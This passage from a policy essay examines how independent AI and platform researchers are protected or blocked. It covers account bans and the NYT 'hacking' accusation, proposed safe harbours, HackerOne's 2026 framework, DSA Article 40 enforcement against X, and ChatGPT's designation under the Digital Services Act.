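OpenAI, marked "partly" in the table, at first protected only security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts. After reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it added "academic model safety research" but left the limits of that phrase unclear. The change is encouraging, because a company set on silencing critics would be unlikely to make it. OpenAI has changed its policies since, so the table describes the start of the debate better than it describes the present.

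The fear of losing an account can shape research even if bans are rare. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy whatever went unpunished. Some choose milder tests, such as studying a model's text when its images might be more dangerous. Others share their findings only with close contacts. A researcher who uses the same account for all her work risks losing access for every project if one of them gets her banned.

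### The "hacking" claim and the subpoenas

OpenAI is not known to have sued a researcher for testing its models, but it has described such testing in a way that worries researchers. In its copyright lawsuit against the company, the New York Times submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT to get the examples.

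OpenAI made this accusation of hacking in its own defence, against a large newspaper that was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, which is very different from threatening an academic. But the Times had obtained its examples by typing prompts, as red teamers do. If using a prompt to make a model do something its developer has forbidden counts as hacking, then so does most research on getting past safeguards. Longpre and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the legal risk is real.

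In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that its demands included private messages about SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups' opposition.

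A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is funding the other side's supporters, and Encode had chosen to take part. OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53 is harder to explain, because Musk's lawsuit was not about that bill. As with X's demand for lost advertising revenue, the best evidence of another motive is the part of the request that goes beyond the stated reason, but this is far from proof, since lawyers routinely ask for more than they need. The recipients were also campaigners, so the subpoenas are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who test its models. Even so, a small research group that had criticised the company might have decided to keep quiet until the case was over.

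### The Samsung television ban

A 2026 case shows how hard it can be to classify a ban. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that a user known as log4j claimed to have lost an OpenAI account after using Codex, the company's coding tool, to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions (work out how they function by analysing their software). The stated reason was a breach of OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse.

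Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied publicly that nobody should lose an account just for reverse engineering. He said the blocks were largely accidental and resulted from difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code had described similar warnings and refusals.

Retaliation is unlikely because the user was studying Samsung's product, so OpenAI had no obvious embarrassment to avoid. Neutral enforcement doesn't fit well either, if Gogineni is right that the rules permit reverse engineering. Error is the remaining explanation, but one engineer's post is weaker evidence than an investigation, and the only public account of the ban comes from the person who reported it. If OpenAI restored the account after a review, that would support Gogineni's explanation.

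Such errors are likely when honest users greatly outnumber criminals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people use a coding tool to take devices apart for honest reasons, and 100 do so to prepare attacks. A filter that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 2% of the others would ban 90 criminals and 200 honest users, so more than two-thirds of its bans would be mistakes. Safety researchers would be wrongly banned more often than the average honest user, because they deliberately send the requests that the filter looks for.

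A mistaken ban interrupts research just as a malicious one does, at least until someone corrects it. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had met similar restrictions, said they made him more inclined to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Switching models can work for someone who needs a research tool, but it doesn't help a researcher who is studying the closed model itself.

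### What a safe harbour would promise

Because motives are hard to prove, researchers have asked for protection that doesn't depend on them. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects research carried out in good faith. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposed one for social media. It would protect people based on how they behaved, whatever their job or employer, so a journalist or hobbyist could qualify as easily as a professor. They would have to meet conditions such as protecting users' privacy, and be able to show in court that they had done so.

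Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea to AI, with a legal part that bars lawsuits and a technical part that bars account suspensions. AI researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end most projects by closing the researcher's account.

A researcher might want to know whether a chatbot will write convincing scam emails in Swahili. Under the legal part, the developer would treat her tests as authorised and waive any terms that forbade them. It would promise not to sue her under the CFAA or under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. If somebody else sued her, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. In return, she would test only the systems covered by the policy, leave other people's data alone, and promptly report what she found. She might have to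 keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days, while the developer fixed the flaw.

The technical part is harder to run, because an automated system detects only that an account is asking for scam emails. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their projects in advance, giving their institution, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the system flagged the Swahili account, staff would look for a matching form and check that the researcher's institution was on an agreed list, that her requests fitted her plan, and that she had not broken the disclosure rules. If they still had doubts, they could suspend her but would have to contact her institution and explain why. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would answer within about 30 days.

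Developers could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would receive its own API keys, give them to researchers it trusted, and be responsible for any misuse. This would prevent a developer from choosing which researchers scrutinize it, as long as it didn't give keys only to friendly institutions.

Neither part covers criminal law. Some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate even as a test, and only a government, not a company, can promise that researchers won't be prosecuted for it.

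### Who judges good faith

Any safe harbour requires someone to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their policies for security research. This leaves almost no protection for the researchers who need it most, those whose results damage the company, because they would have to persuade that same company of their good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider independent judgment of good faith the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

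Courts are independent but slow and expensive, as CCDH has found. An outside reviewer could decide sooner. For account suspensions in particular, a decision that took three years would be useless, because the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

Longpre and colleagues answer a possible objection from developers, that criminals would simply claim to be researchers. They reply that a safe harbour protects only people who followed the rules, and that compliance is judged after the event. A thief who used a chatbot to write scam emails and then sent them would have broken the rules and would get no protection. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which always come after the event.

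It is a weaker answer for suspensions, because a company suspends an account partly to stop harm that may be happening at that moment, and a reviewer who needs 30 days is too slow to help. The danger has also grown since 2024. In the tests described earlier, models broke into real organisations' systems, so an attacker with even a few extra days of access to such a model could do serious damage. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that others might weigh the risks differently and that the question needed more evidence.

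Advance registration addresses much of this objection but makes researchers somewhat less independent. The developer would learn what they planned to test and could adjust the model first. The scheme also favours people at recognised institutions. Southen, an artist, and log4j, an anonymous user, might well not have qualified, though Southen's findings were as useful as those of many professors.

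A fairer arrangement would set stricter conditions for more dangerous tests. Researchers measuring political bias or bad medical advice pose almost no threat, so a company could promise not to suspend them even if they haven't registered. It could require registration for tests of cyberattacks. If it had doubts about one of these tests, it could switch off the dangerous functions and leave the rest of the account open, so the researcher would lose one project for a month instead of all her work.

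### The protection that exists now

The newest framework is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January 2026. HackerOne runs programmes in which businesses pay outsiders to report security flaws. A business that adopts the framework agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The business also promises to support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. The framework covers only systems that the business owns or controls.

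This is close to the legal part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. The announcement doesn't promise protection from account suspensions, though the exemptions from terms of service might imply some. HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the framework. Anthropic is in the announcement's list of HackerOne customers, but that doesn't mean it has accepted the new terms. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so researchers can check for it before they begin.

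The largest developers mostly still use their own rules for outside research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI selects outside red teamers through an application process and commissions their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. These red teamers face little risk of legal action from OpenAI, but the company also decides what they test.

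Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop summarises it, defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do only what they need to prove it exists. These terms suit someone who finds a way into a database, but fit badly with a study of how often Claude gives harmful advice, which needs thousands of answers and may not count as a search for a vulnerability. Researchers must also wait for notice from Anthropic before they disclose a flaw, although the policy supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

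In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a test of whether a chatbot discriminates against women is not obviously security research. The policy also does not prevent civil lawsuits such as X's.

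Researchers sought wider protection through copyright law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, and security researchers already had one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI, and supporters hoped it would extend to other kinds of safety testing. The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research mattered but thought the DMCA was not the main obstacle. Much of the difficulty came from AI companies' control over their own services, and an exemption would not have stopped them from closing a researcher's account.

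## Access required by law

The third premise of the argument that history will repeat itself was that no law obliges a company to keep access open. That was true when Facebook and Twitter closed their APIs. European Union law now obliges the largest platforms and search engines to keep access open, and from January 2027 it will partly cover ChatGPT. How much this helps researchers depends on what they can ask for and how companies respond.

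### What Article 40 requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and had designated 28 by August 2026. The companies that run them must assess and try to reduce "systemic risks", such as illegal content, damage to elections and harm to children or to users' mental health. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

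Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data about these risks. The simpler one, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. A researcher applies to the company, which must give her access without undue delay. She doesn't need to work at a university, but she must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and ask only for the data she needs for her research.

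Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and a national regulator handles these requests. Suppose a Dutch university team wants to know how often TikTok recommended extreme dieting videos to teenagers. The request would go through these steps:

1. The team checks whether public data could answer the question.
2. It applies to the Dutch regulator or to the Irish one, since TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. It must show that it belongs to a research organisation, can keep the data secure, and needs this data to study a systemic risk.
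3. The Irish regulator decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, the team members become vetted researchers, and the regulator sends TikTok a formal request on their behalf.
4. Under Article 40(5), TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes to the request.
5. The regulator has another 15 days to accept or reject the changes. TikTok can also seek mediation.
6. TikTok provides the data under the conditions the regulator has set, for example in a secure room.

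*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the first step, and the regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the conditions for approval.

A company can ask for changes under Article 40(5) only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' need. Facebook could cite privacy and disable the NYU team's accounts, but a company that objects to a vetted request has to convince a regulator. Under the Commission's detailed rules of July 2025, companies may suggest how researchers should access each type of data, but the regulator doesn't have to follow these suggestions.

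### The case against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The detailed reasons came out in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision as supposed proof of European censorship.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Only three employees assessed applications, and none did so full-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave researchers two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

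X also steered rejected applicants towards its paid API. The Commission found that X offered researchers access equivalent to what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, which undermines any claim that X was protecting its users. X had cited data protection when it refused researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that the research must concern risks in the EU, but researchers can live anywhere.

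*Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that under the decision, eligible researchers may also scrape public data without the platform's prior approval, and platforms can't ban this entirely in their terms of service. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay.

Researchers have also enforced Article 40(12) themselves. X had refused data to Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that studies elections. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group free use of its API, without quotas, until 30 June, so that the group could study risks before the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court confirmed an enforceable right to public data, and that researchers can sue in the country where they are based.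 Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free API access in generous volumes, faster decisions, and terms of service that let eligible researchers scrape public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, welcomes the promises but suspects X may have made them only to avoid daily penalties. A tracker in which researchers record their applications had no record of X giving any applicant direct access. The plan came roughly three years after the duty took effect, so a company that resists can delay access for longer than many research grants last.

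### Meta, TikTok and the quality of the data

X is the worst case documented, but the Commission has also accused companies with larger research programmes. In October 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok told TechInformed that it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams, and that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA "in direct tension" with EU data protection law. The number of teams doesn't show that access was adequate, because all of them could have received incomplete data.

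The Commission can settle such a case if the company makes binding commitments. It did this with Meta on 30 November 2026, but the commitments described in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta provides a tool for monitoring elections in real time, as it once did with CrowdTangle.

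Approved researchers may still not see what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that platforms decide which formats, account types and older records to include, and that earlier work found differences between the resulting data and the service itself. A team that relies on the official API can repeat the mistake of the researchers who trusted Facebook's flawed data, unless it also scrapes some pages to check. This is partly why the Commission's position on scraping is valuable.

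### The first requests for non-public data

Researchers could not use Article 40(4) until October 2025, about 20 months later than planned. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had already gone through the procedure in a pilot project, so they were better prepared than most. On 19 February 2026, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, it had not proved that it qualified for vetted status or said enough about its independence from commercial interests.

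The Irish regulator, not TikTok, rejected this application. The law gives the decision to a public authority, so the company can't turn away a critic, but the authority can be strict too, especially when it has no earlier cases to follow. The regulator did give reasons, which the team can use if it applies again.

Other researchers had got no further by the spring. On 20 May, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access. The day before, the Commission and several national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first formal requests. Nearly seven months without any data is a poor start, but it is little evidence of how the system will work once regulators have approved a few cases.

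### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI assistant to face the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The DSA has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal reports about 159.1 million for the following six months, three and a half times the threshold.

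Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT clearly fits the definition when it searches the web, because it finds information across websites and links to it. They also argued that ChatGPT acts as a search engine when it answers only from its training, since users want the same thing from it. This second argument is weaker, because a search engine leads people to websites, whereas a model answering from its training usually can't tell them where a fact came from.

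The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses and searches. Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the classification defensible but points out that lawmakers wrote the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, while a chatbot also produces its own. He expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users.

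It is still unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. Duties that covered only those answers would miss more than half of what people ask, probably including many conversations about suicide or loneliness, which don't need a web search. OpenAI responded to the designation by saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. The company may intend to accept the duties for search and contest them for the rest of ChatGPT.

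*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives two reasons for a broader reading. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. Even if they don't, the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT finds and how it presents them, so the risk assessment should cover the model too. But the paper also notes that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its private messages. OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat is more like the messages.

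### What researchers could request from OpenAI

Requests about search and citations have the firmest legal basis. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT links to each European news publisher, how it ranks sources, and how many users click the links. She could learn something about the links and rankings by querying ChatGPT, but only OpenAI has the click data.

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that abandoned its Instagram study, has already made a similar request for data from Google. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group sent the request to the German regulator in October 2025, in the first week of the new rules. The group had already found by searching that some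 summaries named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office, but it couldn't tell from searches whether newspapers were losing readers.

The Google request is simpler than one to OpenAI would be, because AI Overviews are plainly part of a search engine. Its progress will therefore be a useful early sign. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine described AlgorithmWatch as already using its vetted access, but did not mention any data that Google had supplied.

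Article 40(12) gives researchers access to less data from ChatGPT than from X, because one user can't see another's chats. Some material is public, such as descriptions of the custom chatbots that users publish, and OpenAI will also have to publish a database of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT. The most important question is whether the answers to a researcher's own prompts count as publicly accessible, since anyone can use ChatGPT but it generates each answer only on request. If regulators accept such answers as public data, the Commission's reasoning about scraping could protect researchers who query the app automatically, as Wang and colleagues did while trying to avoid detection. No regulator or court is known to have decided this.

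OpenAI's risk assessments will be easier to obtain because the DSA requires companies to publish them and the results of outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call such documents lengthy, legalistic and hard to understand. They built a searchable library of them. A vetted researcher might request the test results behind a claim in ChatGPT's assessment, such as a claim that a new safeguard had halved the number of harmful answers to teenagers.

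Conversation records are the hardest case and would be the most useful for measuring how common a problem is in real use. A researcher would first have to persuade the regulator that chat falls within the designation, then show why she needs conversations and not just totals. OpenAI couldn't object on privacy alone, since it is not one of the two grounds in Article 40(5), but it could argue that the records are confidential information. The regulator would have to consider privacy when setting the conditions, and could let her count conversations in a secure room without taking any text away. If OpenAI introduced the encryption it has said it is developing, it might be able to object on the other ground, that it no longer has the data.

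Model internals seem the hardest to get access to. OpenAI would call the weights a trade secret, with good reason, and a researcher would struggle to show that the research required them. Article 40 doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as prepared sets of anonymous totals. OpenAI could similarly refuse to run a model's activations for a researcher, arguing that it would have to create them. Article 40 also probably doesn't cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally, since that model isn't part of the service Europeans use. Research on dangerous capabilities before release would therefore still depend on the company's consent.

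Even a successful request would take months. If a team applied in early January 2027, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for ChatGPT, could take until about the end of April to decide. Objections could add another month, and any mediation and the delivery of the data would come after that. The Mount Sinai team, which needed no permission, published within seven weeks.

### The EU's code of practice for AI

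The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. The Commission published the Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and to severe dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. After release, they should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its written reasoning, where these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is far more than an ordinary account provides, and closer to what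 safety researchers need than anything in Article 40.

The code also protects these evaluators from "legal or technical retaliation", including lawsuits and account bans, for their tests or publications. In return, they must not misuse users' data, endanger the public or deliberately disrupt the service. They must also follow the company's disclosure rules, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms closely resemble the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024.

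The code's main weakness is that the company selects the evaluators. The company must publish its criteria, but the code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator. The protection seems to cover only people the company has admitted, so someone like Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney from his own account, would probably not benefit. Under Article 40, researchers choose the question and a public authority decides who qualifies, but the law, unlike the code, was not designed to give researchers access to a model.

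### Audits and American law

Legislators who want outside scrutiny of AI often require audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does. An auditor checks whether a company has met a standard or kept its own promises, so someone else has usually chosen the question, whereas a researcher can ask about a problem that no standard covers. An auditor might confirm that ChatGPT Health has a suicide hotline banner and that OpenAI tests it regularly. Few standards would have required the auditor to add normal laboratory results to a test message, as the Mount Sinai team did.

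Auditors have an important advantage because they can see internal records and employees' procedures, which the Mount Sinai team could not, and because a law can require a company to let them in every year. The DSA therefore requires both yearly audits and access for researchers. A law that requires only audits, however good, gives researchers no more access to a company's records.

The United States has no federal law that gives independent researchers a right to data from platforms or AI developers. Senators have proposed one for social media, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give outside evaluators access. American researchers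 also lack a general legal safe harbour. They can use Article 40(12) to study risks in the EU, but not to study how ChatGPT affects teenagers in the United States.

### Slow and narrow rights

The record so far supports the argument that legal access does little good if it arrives late and covers only what lawyers have anticipated. Researchers have to name the data they need before they know what the company holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that the requirement to prove that data is necessary could therefore block requests for non-public data, much as platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data. The Commission's rules require companies to publish an inventory of their data, which should help, but a company can describe its data vaguely.

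The cost of applying also favours large institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and funding to get through the application process. Those least able to afford a lawyer may still have only the free accounts they had before the law.

Delay is worse for AI than for social media. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5, about as long as a regulator may take to decide on one request. By the time a team received records of how people used a model, OpenAI might have replaced it. The records could still show how people's use of chatbots was changing, but they would do little to help researchers warn about the current product.

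Mandatory access could also do harm if companies used it as an excuse to close other channels. A developer might end a free research programme and tell everyone to apply to the regulator, or ban automated queries because an official procedure exists. The decision against X offers some protection against this for public data, since the Commission rejected X's ban on scraping even though X also had an application process.

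Legal access is slow, but without it researchers often cannot get records that only the company holds. X was approving about one application in 21, and it changed its terms only after a fine. Democracy Reporting International got its data by going to court, which Facebook's researchers could not have done in 2018. Both results took time, but X could not reverse them at will. Researchers will be able to make such claims for ChatGPT from January 2027, and the limits of that right will depend on the first requests that OpenAI contests.
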